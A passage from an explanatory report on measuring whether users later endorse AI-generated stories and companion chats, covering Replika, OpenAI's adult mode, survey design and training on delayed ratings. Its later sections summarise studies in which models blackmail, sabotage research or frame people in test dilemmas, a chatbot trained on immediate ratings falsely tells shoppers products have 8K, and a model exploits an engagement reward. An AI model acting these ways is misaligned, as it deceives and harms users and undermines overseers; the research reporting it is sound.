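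The formula won't separate the causes perfectly. Someone who disapproves of erotica may blame it for tiredness that had another cause, or may really have lost sleep because they felt guilty. Developers should therefore also look at behaviour, such as whether the user keeps breaking their own limits.

Some moral disapproval is a considered judgement and shouldn't be subtracted as an error. If a user believes, on reflection, that reading erotica is wrong, then an evening spent reading it wasn't worthwhile by their own standards. The developer should respect that belief by making erotic content easy for the user to block and hard to unblock on impulse, but shouldn't use it to decide what other adults can read. The full regret score should therefore guide the user's own settings, while only the part due to harm or bad writing should help train a model for everybody.

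### Replika removes erotic role-play

Removing erotic content can also hurt the people who valued it. Luka, which makes Replika, had offered erotic role-play to paying subscribers. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Around the same time, users in other countries found that their companions were refusing erotic role-play and changing the subject, sometimes in relationships that had lasted for years.

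Many users were distraught and wrote that their companion had become cold or seemed like a different person. Moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. In late March, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February go back to the earlier version.

The grief does not prove that users endorsed the relationship, since somebody dependent on a companion they would rather not have could be just as upset to lose it suddenly. The change affected the companion's manner as well as the sex, so users may have been mourning its affection. People who were relieved or indifferent also had less reason to post on a forum.

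Luka's offer in March was a better test of endorsement. By then, users had spent several weeks without erotic role-play and could compare having it with not having it. A company in that position could record who goes back and who doesn't, then ask both groups some months later whether they are glad of their choice. Some users might return only to relieve their distress, so the later answers are better evidence of endorsement than the number who return.

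The episode also shows that withdrawing a feature can itself cause harm. Even a company with good evidence that users regret erotic role-play should give them notice and let them end it gradually, because someone who regrets a relationship may still be badly hurt if it ends overnight.

### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI made the opposite decision in October 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon generate erotica for verified adults. He presented the change as a way to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). In a post quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT*, Altman wrote that the company had mitigated serious mental health issues and could now safely relax most restrictions.

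OpenAI planned to launch the feature, widely known as adult mode, in December 2025. It postponed the launch to early 2026, then delayed it again, saying it had higher priorities and that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. In late March 2026, it shelved the plan indefinitely.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons for the decision. Advisers feared that explicit conversations would foster unhealthy attachments, and some staff doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission. Investors saw little profit in it compared with the risk to OpenAI's reputation. Engineers had trouble getting models to write explicit material without also producing illegal scenarios.

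The company's age estimates were also wrong about 10% of the time. If the errors were equally common for adults and minors, the company would have treated about one minor in ten as an adult. Because erotic content for minors is unacceptable whatever the benefit to adults, that error rate alone was enough to stop the launch.

OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before it made a product decision. Doing the research first is sensible, but shame will complicate the results. If participants feel bad after explicit chats, researchers will need to know who already disapproved of erotica, or they could mistake moral conflict for harm caused by the chatbot. They will also need to ask participants who are content with their use about sleep, work and relationships, because people can be content with use that harms them.

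Shelving the feature also has a downside, because some adults would have enjoyed it and been glad of it later. The Next Web notes that smaller and less scrutinised companies already serve the market for AI erotica, so some of those adults will have gone to apps with weaker safeguards.

The plan was still on hold in September 2026. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in a Brazilian newspaper, reported that OpenAI had set no launch date but had not cancelled it. ChatGPT would discuss sexual health and relationships, but could still refuse requests for explicit content, even from adults.

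## Measuring later endorsement and wellbeing

OpenAI's wish for long-term research on explicit chats raises a practical question for any developer of generated entertainment, which is what to ask people and when. The main instruments are listed here in order of their distance from the session:

| Instrument | Sample item | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instant rating | Are you satisfied with this chapter? | A tap, and a break in the story |
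| Next-day rating | How much did you enjoy last night's reading? | A message that many people ignore |
| Worth-your-time or regret question | Was last night's reading worth your time? | The same, plus a follow-up question about why |
| Self-set limit | When should tonight's reading stop? | Building the tool and prompting people to use it |
| Payment to give the product up | What is the least you would accept to go without the app for four weeks? | Real money, and a month without the product |
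| WHO-5, a general wellbeing index | I have felt cheerful and in good spirits | Five questions, put to thousands of people |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | I am no longer close to anyone | Twenty questions, put to thousands of people |
| PHQ-4, a screen for anxiety and depression | Feeling down, depressed or hopeless | Four questions, and a duty to help people who score badly |

### Rating a session now or tomorrow

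An instant rating captures details that a reader will have forgotten by morning, such as a clumsy line of dialogue. Its main bias is towards the reader's mood at the time, and people also tend to rate generously. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of staff from seven large platforms, several of whom found it hard to get any answer but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once used the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which make it easier to distinguish a decent video from a great one.

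Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe the instant satisfaction question on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, which appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. They compared the answers with behaviour and found that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with the others. This shows that people don't answer at random. But a question that always agreed with behaviour would be redundant. The answers are most useful when they disagree with behaviour, as when a reader taps through nine chapters and then says they weren't satisfied.

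By the next day the reader knows how tired they are, but has to judge the experience from memory. People tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its ending, and give little weight to how long it lasted. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water twice, once for 60 seconds and once for 90, with the water warming slightly over the last 30. Given a choice of which trial to repeat, most people picked the longer one, which involved more pain overall but ended less painfully.

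A simple version of the peak-end rule predicts that people remember an experience as the average of its peak and its end. Suppose a reader would rate four chapters 5, 5, 5 and 9 out of 10 on one night, and 7, 7, 7 and 6 on another. The second night has the higher average, 6.75 compared with 6, but the rule predicts that the reader would remember the first as a 9 and the second as a 6.5. A developer who relied on next-day ratings would therefore learn to write excellent endings and neglect the middle.

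Someone who treasures a great ending isn't necessarily making a mistake, so the developer shouldn't automatically correct for the ending's influence on ratings. It can ask a small random group to rate every chapter, then compare their next-day ratings with the average of their chapter ratings. Readers' neglect of length is easier to address, because the question can state the length, as in "You read nine chapters, until 1.50. Was it worth the time?"

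### Worth your time, or regret

Unlike a question about enjoyment, a question about whether an evening was worth the time asks readers to consider what else they could have done with it. But Cunningham and colleagues call "worth your time" a low bar that doesn't separate "somewhat" from "very" worthwhile. A question about regret may instead make answers too negative by suggesting to readers that they have something to regret. A developer could give each wording to half of its sample and report both results.

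Small changes in wording matter a lot. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff at several platforms got significantly different answers when they asked users whether a post made them angry and whether it would anger people in general. Asking about other people is an old way to get around embarrassment and might help with erotica, but readers then say what they think of other people's experience instead of reporting their own.

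Companies can exploit this sensitivity to wording. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That choice may have been sensible, but a company could also search for the wording that makes its product look best. It should commit to the wording before it sees any results, especially if it plans to train on the answers.

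Surveys that ask people whether they endorse what they watched also need to ask for their reasons. When YouTube viewers told Mozilla why they had watched videos they didn't want recommended again, some called the videos guilty pleasures, some said clickbait had drawn them in, and some said they had clicked by accident. Of these reasons, only clickbait clearly points to a fault in the content.

### Limits and payments

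A reader who sets a ten o'clock limit reveals a plan they are willing to enforce, but few people look for such settings. At most of the platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, no more than a few percent of users touched any control over what they saw, apart from choosing whom to follow. Use also depends heavily on the default. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35% kept them hidden when the setting was already on.

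If 1% of readers set a bedtime, we can't conclude that the other 99% are happy to read all night. Most people who had the limit-setting tool in Allcott and colleagues' experiment used it, but surveys had walked them through it. A developer who wants to measure demand for limits should ask every reader in the sample, with "no limit" as an equally easy answer. Even then, the developer will miss demand from naive readers, who expect to stop without help.

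The payment question measures how much people value a product as a whole, including benefits nobody thought to ask about. To encourage honest answers, a developer can ask readers for the lowest sum they would accept for a four-week break, then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the reader's price, the developer pays the offer and locks the account. Otherwise nothing happens. Readers don't gain by exaggerating, because someone who would accept $20 but asks for $30 will miss out on an offer of $25.

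The main bias is that the price reflects how much people want the product as well as how much they like it. Parfit's imaginary addict gets no pleasure from the drug but would still demand a large sum to go without it for a month. Wealthier readers will also ask for more because $20 matters less to them. The developer can detect some of this by asking for the price of a break starting tonight and of one starting next month, since a much higher price for tonight suggests present bias. It can also ask again after the break. If someone wanted $60 before it and would accept $25 for a second month away, habit or fear of missing the story probably accounted for part of the first figure, though they may also have found a new hobby.

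### Why wellbeing scales rarely register one product

Respondents to the WHO-5 rate how often five statements have been true over the past two weeks, each from 0 to 5. Multiplying the total by four gives a score from 0 to 100. The PHQ-4 covers the same period and is scored from 0 to 12, with higher scores for worse symptoms. Guingrich and Graziano gave the UCLA scale four times in their three-week chatbot trial, using a version with 20 answers scored from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 60.

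None of these scales mentions the product, so people have no reason to defend it or apologise for it. But everything else in a person's life affects the score too, including their job, their health and their marriage. The effect of a single app has to stand out from all of that. A rule of thumb gives the number of people that a comparison of two groups needs:

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations, and the formula gives the group size needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 400 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 6,400. If WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a difference of 0.05 is one point, the average change if one reader in four moved up one step on one question.

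Effects of this size are typical for social media. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to how a platform ranks posts usually shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed. It found no difference in general wellbeing between them and a group who had gone without the change for six months.

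Narrower questions are more sensitive. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives designed mainly to reduce political hostility. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing over six months, but scores on four questions about people's experiences on the platforms in the previous two weeks fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from two alternatives, which added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes, so a change meant to benefit society made the feed slightly less pleasant.

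Developers could ask people directly how a product has affected them, but the answers may be unreliable. Guingrich and Graziano asked participants how harmful or helpful their daily chatbot conversations or word games had been to their relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects, yet the chatbot group overall did not differ from the word-game group in social health. Some people may have been affected in opposite ways that cancelled out in the group results, while others may have been guessing.

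### People who never answer

Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of video views, and Li and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of those prompts get a click. That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. A large platform still collects many answers, but the people who give them are unusual.

TikTok corrects for uneven response rates by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, trained a model to predict the chance that a given user would answer a given survey, partly from how many surveys they had answered before. They then weighted each answer by one divided by that chance.

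Suppose a story has 200 devoted readers, of whom 90% are glad they read it, and 800 casual readers, of whom 40% are. Half of the devoted readers answer the survey, but only 5% of the casual readers do. The developer receives 100 answers from the first group, 90 of them glad, and 40 from the second, 16 of them glad. The unweighted result is 106 out of 140, or 76%. Weighting each devoted reader's answer by 2 and each casual reader's by 20 gives 500 out of 1,000, or 50%, which is the true share among all readers.

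The correction works only if the casual readers who answer resemble those who don't. If people who are ashamed of last night's story delete the survey, weighting the answers by past behaviour won't fully correct for their absence. A developer can at least report how much the missing answers could change the result. If 1,000 people get a survey, 300 answer and 240 are glad, then the share of all 1,000 who are glad could be anything from 24% to 94%. The developer could narrow that range more by paying a random group of non-responders to answer than by using any formula.

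The most serious gap is people who quit, because a survey inside the app never reaches them. Approval among the remaining users can look high, as with the family saga that most readers abandoned, and it could even rise because the unhappiest users left. The developer needs to get permission at sign-up to email people later, and should treat a refusal as a missing answer.

Research studies also lose participants. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey, 5,700 to the second and 3,739 to the third. Dropout didn't differ significantly between the groups, so their comparison of the feeds is still informative. A developer who used the average satisfaction of the last 3,739 people to describe all users would have much weaker evidence.

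### Platforms that rank by survey answers

Social media companies have used such answers the longest. In 2016, Facebook was asking tens of thousands of people a day to rate stories from one to five stars by how much they had wanted to see them (Zhang and Chen, *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*, 2016). In 2019, it added the question "Is this post worth your time?" and began to favour links that it predicted people would find worthwhile (Facebook, *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*, 2019). Facebook mostly collects these answers outside people's immediate reactions to a post, according to Gupta (*Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, 2021). Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to this question cut views of misinformation by 12% in a 15-day test in 2020.

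YouTube first targeted clicks, then added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time had its own problem. YouTube gives the example of an executive who admitted that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. The company now asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts time as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. This is a clear improvement on counting hours, but each rating covers only one video, and a reader who gave four stars to each of nine chapters could still think that nine was too many.

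Because so few people answer, all of these companies train models to predict what everyone else would have answered. The predictions can be poor. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Such a weak signal can still improve a feed when a company applies it to billions of choices, but it is a very weak guide to whether a particular reader was glad of a particular night.

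More recent models may do better. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey that asks how well a video matches the viewer's interests. Meta's older rules were right 48.3% of the time when they identified a video as a good match, and the new model was right 63.2% of the time. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%. This is good evidence that a company can ask people what they like without losing business. But the question appears right after the video, so the result doesn't measure regret the next day.

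How long a company tests a change can also determine whether the company keeps it. Three weeks after YouTube began to demote tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5%. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compare engagement with stated preferences most directly, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and, for each tweet, said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

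Twitter users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent tweets. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower, and the political tweets it chose were also much angrier. The algorithm had a far larger effect on use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter experiment in which people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

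Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's tweets by that person's own answers. The new selection was happier, less angry and less partisan, mostly because it removed tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so selecting tweets by what people say they want can also produce a one-sided feed.

The study is limited as evidence about endorsement because participants rated each tweet right after reading it, though these ratings were more deliberate than a like. The re-sorting also had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from. For a story generator, the most useful lesson is that a small average gain concealed a loss in one category. A developer should look at ghost stories, romance and erotica separately before concluding that readers approve of a change.

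Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. When the participants built a feed for an imaginary person, they chose better sources but still kept some posts for fun. The researchers excluded people who showed no gap between what they said they wanted and what they engaged with, so the study can't measure how common the gap is.

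*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested whether interviews about what people want could produce a better feed. Participants preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and the standard feed 29% of the time. A more structured manual method did no better than the standard feed. An interview suits a story generator because the reader is already talking to it.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes an experiment in which people viewed engagement-ranked feeds favourably but tended to form less accurate beliefs from them. Fiction doesn't have to be accurate, but the result is a reason for caution about AI companions that give advice.

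### Satisfaction and wellbeing among Replika users

*Confiding in AI* (2026), an undergraduate thesis from Princeton, examines the same question for AI companions. It reanalyses 36,027 messages and replies from 52 people's conversations with Replika in Guingrich and Graziano's trial. The student labelled what the users and the chatbot did in each exchange, then compared the labels with how much participants liked the chatbot and how their wellbeing changed over the 21 days.

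Liking the chatbot did not correlate with wellbeing. People who liked it more tended to praise it and treat it as someone close to them, but they also expressed more distress, criticised themselves more and returned more often to the same negative thoughts. People whose self-esteem, social health and loneliness worsened tended to show a largely different set of signs of distress. The thesis concludes that users' satisfaction with a companion chatbot is not a reliable proxy for their wellbeing.

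With 52 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant, so the thesis can't rule out a modest link in either direction. But a satisfaction score would need a much stronger correlation to stand in for wellbeing, and a sample of this size would probably have revealed one. The results for particular kinds of message are less reliable, because the student tested 44 labels against several outcomes and some would correlate by chance. They also can't show whether Replika encouraged people to dwell on their troubles or whether troubled people valued having someone to tell.

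### A small set of measures for the midnight chapter

Four measures could be enough for the developer of the midnight story. The first is to ask readers when they open the app in the evening, "How late would you like to read tonight?" Comparing their answers with when they stop shows how often they read later than they planned. This comparison would not distinguish a lapse in self-control from a chapter that turned out to be worth staying up for.

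The second goes to a random sample of readers the following evening. It states how many chapters they read and when they stopped, then asks whether the night was worth the time and why. The first question offers several grades of yes. This would separate many of the lapses from the happy surprises, but it would miss faults that take longer to appear, such as a voice in the cellar that the story never explains.

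A month after people start, the developer should therefore email all of them, including those who have deleted the app, to ask whether they are glad they started. The email should summarize what they read and offer a small payment for replying. This reaches people who quit and allows for the unexplained voice, but readers still have to guess what the month would have been like without the story.

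The developer could occasionally offer a random group a paid four-week break, using the random offers described above, and give everyone the WHO-5 before and after the four weeks. Among readers who name the same price, chance decides who takes the break, so comparing those who take it with those who don't shows how the app affects their wellbeing. With 400 people on each side, the comparison would miss effects much smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. It would also exclude readers who refuse every price on offer, including some who love the story and perhaps some whom it harms.

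## Training a model on what users endorse later

A developer who asks readers whether last night's reading was worth their time can also train the model on the answers, using much the same methods that Meta used for engagement. The main difference is that most chapters never get a later judgement, so the developer has to predict it.

### A procedure in five steps

The developer starts by collecting delayed ratings from a random sample of readers. During this period, it should also randomise some chapter endings by having the model draft both a cliffhanger and a calm ending, then showing the reader one at random. Otherwise, people with free mornings might read further, meet more cliffhangers and rate their nights of reading more highly because they could sleep in. The developer would then wrongly attribute the higher ratings to the cliffhangers.

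Next, the developer trains a predictor of the delayed rating from session data, such as the text of the chapters, any thumbs up, and how long the reader continued past their planned stopping time. The developer should set aside the ratings from some readers to test the predictor. The predictor can then fill in ratings for the many sessions without one. But it can't score a new draft during training, because nobody has read the draft, so there is no thumbs up or stopping time to use. To score drafts, the developer needs to train a reward model on both the real and filled-in ratings, with only the story so far and the draft as inputs.

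The third step is to combine the predicted later rating with the instant one:

reward = (1 − w) × rating now + w × rating later

Here w is the weight on later endorsement, and 1 − w is the weight on immediate gratification. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a cliffhanger scores 0.8 now and 0.4 later, while a resting point scores 0.7 both times. The cliffhanger's reward is 0.8 − 0.4w and the resting point's is always 0.7, so the resting point earns the higher reward once w is above 0.25.

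The fourth step is reinforcement learning, with a penalty that limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. Suppose the model began by writing each ending half the time and the penalty strength is 0.1. The idealised formula from the earlier cliffhanger example then gives these results:

| Weight on later endorsement | Cliffhanger's reward | Resting point's reward | Chapters that end at a resting point |
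|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 95% |

The weight determines which ending the model favours, and the penalty limits how strongly. With equal weights, more than a quarter of chapters still end on a cliffhanger, which is probably fine for a ghost story.

Finally, the developer gives the new model to a random group of readers, keeps another group on the old one, and collects delayed ratings from both. If the predicted ratings rose during training but the real ones didn't, the developer should discard the new model, add these ratings to the training data, and try again.

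When session data predict later ratings poorly, the safest prediction for any chapter is close to the average, so the predicted difference between two endings will be smaller than the real one. If the predictor gives the cliffhanger 0.5 and the resting point 0.6, instead of 0.4 and 0.7, the resting point scores higher overall only when w is above 0.5. A developer who set w at 0.4 would believe they were favouring later endorsement while training the model to write more cliffhangers.

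No formula gives the right weight. The developer could train several models, each with a different weight, assign readers to them at random, and choose the model whose readers are most glad a month later that they used it. This still involves a value judgement, since it treats readers' opinion a month later as the one that matters most, but it's better than choosing a weight without testing it.

### Predicting judgements that take months

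A reader may not learn for weeks that the voice in the cellar led nowhere, and a developer can't wait that long to assess every version of a model. Economists face the same problem with job training, whose effects on a career take years to appear. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several short-term outcomes into a surrogate index, which is the long-term outcome expected for a person given those short-term outcomes and the person's characteristics before the training.

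The method needs two datasets. One comes from an experiment too recent to show long-term outcomes. The other is older and includes both short-term and long-term outcomes, but needn't include the experiment's treatment. The researcher uses the older data to learn how short-term outcomes predict long-term ones, then applies that relationship to the experiment.

Suppose that in last year's data, each extra point on the next-day rating was associated with a 0.5-point increase in gladness after a month, and each extra late night per week with a 0.3-point decrease. A new model raises next-day ratings by 0.4 points and adds one late night a week. The index predicts that gladness after a month will change by (0.4 × 0.5) − (1 × 0.3) = −0.1 points. The new model looks slightly worse on the index, although readers rate it higher the next day.

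This prediction depends on three assumptions. The groups in the experiment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The new model must affect later gladness only through the short-term outcomes in the index. And the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes must be the same in both datasets. A model that begins mysteries it can't resolve would violate the second assumption, because users would be disappointed only after the last short-term measurement.

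Athey and colleagues give an advertising example that applies closely to cliffhangers. If a company's past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. If the company then runs a clickbait advertisement, many people with no interest in buying will click on it, and an index based only on clicks would predict too many purchases. Adding time spent on the website to the index should reduce the error. A story developer should likewise avoid relying only on taps for the next chapter.

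Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results from the Riverside site and used the other three sites to learn how early outcomes relate to later ones. Six quarters of employment, earnings and benefits data were enough to produce estimates close to Riverside's actual results over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller for employment. Employment in one year is a natural guide to employment in the next, but it is much less clear how closely a reader's rating on Tuesday predicts their view of the whole month.

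A developer also has many weak signals, such as pauses, skimmed paragraphs and deleted messages. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026) propose using regularised regression to build the index from such noisy measures. Regularisation shrinks the weights on individual signals, so the index is less likely to fit noise.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities had learned about predicting long-term effects from short-term ones. The two are usually in the same direction. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts also found it hard to improve on a very simple predictor, the short-term effect on the outcome they cared about. A story developer that wants to know what users will say after a month might therefore do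 nearly as well by asking them the same question after one week as by building an elaborate predictive index.

Changes to content quality are one of the exceptions, and cliffhangers and padding are arguably matters of quality. Facebook once gave some users a feed with fewer quality filters. The largest effects came from switching off the filters against clickbait and pages built to show ads. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Even the long-term results measure only activity, so they can't show which feed people were glad to have had.

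The experts at the workshop preferred to learn predictors from experiments rather than from ordinary usage data, because heavy users differ from light ones in ways that the data don't record, such as free time. In a 21-month experiment on the radio service Pandora, methods based on ordinary usage data sometimes got even the direction of the long-term effect wrong. But learning from experiments requires at least as many long experiments as there are signals in a company's index, and few companies have run enough.

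Training requires a better predictor than evaluation does, because the developer uses the predictor to choose what users get. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested this use with customers' revenue over 18 months. A policy chosen to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy, while one based on a surrogate index did better. According to Sigerson and colleagues, using the index also gave similar results to using the true 18-month outcome, though that comparison had little statistical power.

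### Asking for feedback after simulated consequences

A developer can simulate consequences and show them to the rater instead of waiting for them to happen. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed this method for advice chatbots in *RLHS*. They argue that someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and that the chatbot can influence the guess. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for making people optimistic.

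In the main experiments, a simulated customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot had a table of three products' prices and features, which the customer couldn't see. The customer asked questions and decided whether to buy. In ordinary training, a larger language model playing the customer then compared two of these conversations and picked the better one. In the new method, the larger model was told whether the product had the feature before it compared the conversations. Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with restaurant recommendations and advice about courses.

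As training on immediate feedback continued, simulated satisfaction rose while the actual value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained this way said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one chatbot or the other. The participants rated the service before and after they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and could then return it:

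| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. However, the purchases were imaginary, and each had a correct answer in a table, while no table lists whether a reader will be glad to have read a chapter.

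Cliffhangers do resemble the shopping test, because they lead readers to expect a resolution that later chapters may not deliver. A developer could have the model continue the story for ten chapters from each candidate ending, then show raters how the mystery turned out. Raters would mark down an ending that introduced a voice in the cellar if the later chapters never explained it. This seems the most promising use of the method for entertainment, since the consequences are text that the model can generate.

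Simulating how the reader will feel the next morning is much harder. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes need not reward the chatbot for deception, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot made the user believe. But those mistakes can still distort training in other ways. If the simulator has learned from its training text that people always regret late nights, the story model will learn to urge every reader to stop and go to bed. The developer would have to check the simulated regrets against those of real readers.

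### Inferring value from return visits

People who won't answer surveys still decide whether to come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose using the timing of return visits to separate impulse from value. They assume that a session can draw someone back in two ways. Its moreishness creates a pull that fades quickly, while its value creates one that fades slowly. In simplified notation, the rate at which a user returns is:

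return rate = base rate + Σ [m × f × e^(−f × t) + v × s × e^(−s × t)]

The sum runs over past sessions, and t is the time since each one. For each session, m measures its moreish pull and v measures its value. The parameters f and s set how fast the effects of m and v fade, respectively, with f larger than s.

Suppose one session has an m of 0.4 and a v of 0.1, and another has an m of 0.1 and a v of 0.4. Each leads directly to 0.5 extra visits on average, so a simple count of return visits can't distinguish them. But if f is 4 per day and s is 1, the moreish session initially raises the return rate by 1.7 visits a day, and the valuable one by 0.8. A day later, the increases are about 0.07 and 0.15. The moreish session brings the reader back the same night, while the valuable one is more likely to bring them back later in the week.

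Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data on users' visits will reveal both the moreishness and the value of items. In simulations, recommending items by their estimated value gave users the most value possible. Recommending them by moreishness and value combined gave only about half as much, even when the two conflicted only slightly.

The simulated users behaved as the theory assumes, so the simulations can't show whether real people do. One simulation used about a million sessions to learn a single user's tastes, so a company would have to pool data from similar readers, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest. Their proof also requires that a session's content doesn't depend on when the user visited before, which isn't true of a serial story that picks up where the reader left off.

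The assumption that impulse fades quickly is also doubtful for companions and cliffhangers. Someone may think about the cellar door all week, or return for months because the brother sounded hurt when they left. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction, in which people keep returning regardless of their experience. In the experiment on social media habits described earlier, an effect on use lasted for weeks after the payments stopped. A slow-fading pull is therefore a useful extra input to the predictor, but it shouldn't replace asking people.

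### Training on written principles

A developer can also write a document describing how the model should treat people and train the model to follow it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Claude should avoid encouraging excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's interest. Acceptable kinds of reliance are those the person "would endorse on reflection", such as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. Similarly, someone who asks for a ghost story usually just wants the story.

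The document says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives. It also warns against moralising and paternalism. These principles apply to situations that no survey has covered, and readers can examine them before signing up. But the model has to judge what a person would endorse, and the document doesn't measure whether those judgments are correct.

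In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training carries over to new situations. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

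A quite different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked as well with far less text. Claude drafted each answer, then revised it against the relevant part of the constitution. Without the revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

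By contrast, training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results on separate audits. This suggests that training a story model on a thousand examples of calm chapter endings might teach it to end chapters calmly and nothing else. Examples that explain why a tired reader might want a stopping place, and why another might want a cliffhanger, may carry over better to other situations, such as when a user says goodbye or asks for one more scene.

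Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that explanations affect what a model learns. They trained models on documents discussing a written specification before giving the models behavioural training. Two models given identical behavioural training could generalise to different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed.

Kutasov and colleagues show that some methods generalise much better than others, but not that any method generalises everywhere. They tested a limited set of situations, so they can't rule out bad behaviour in others. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a flawed reward. A developer who teaches a story model good principles and then rewards it for session length should therefore be prepared for the model to exploit that reward.

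Role-play may be a particular weak spot. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model falls back on what it learned from fiction when it isn't playing the character that Anthropic trained. A model playing the heroine's brother is also playing a different character, so a developer should test the model's principles in long role-play as well as in ordinary conversation. None of these experiments involved entertainment or asked users what they were glad of, so delayed ratings are still needed as a check.

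### Letting users choose

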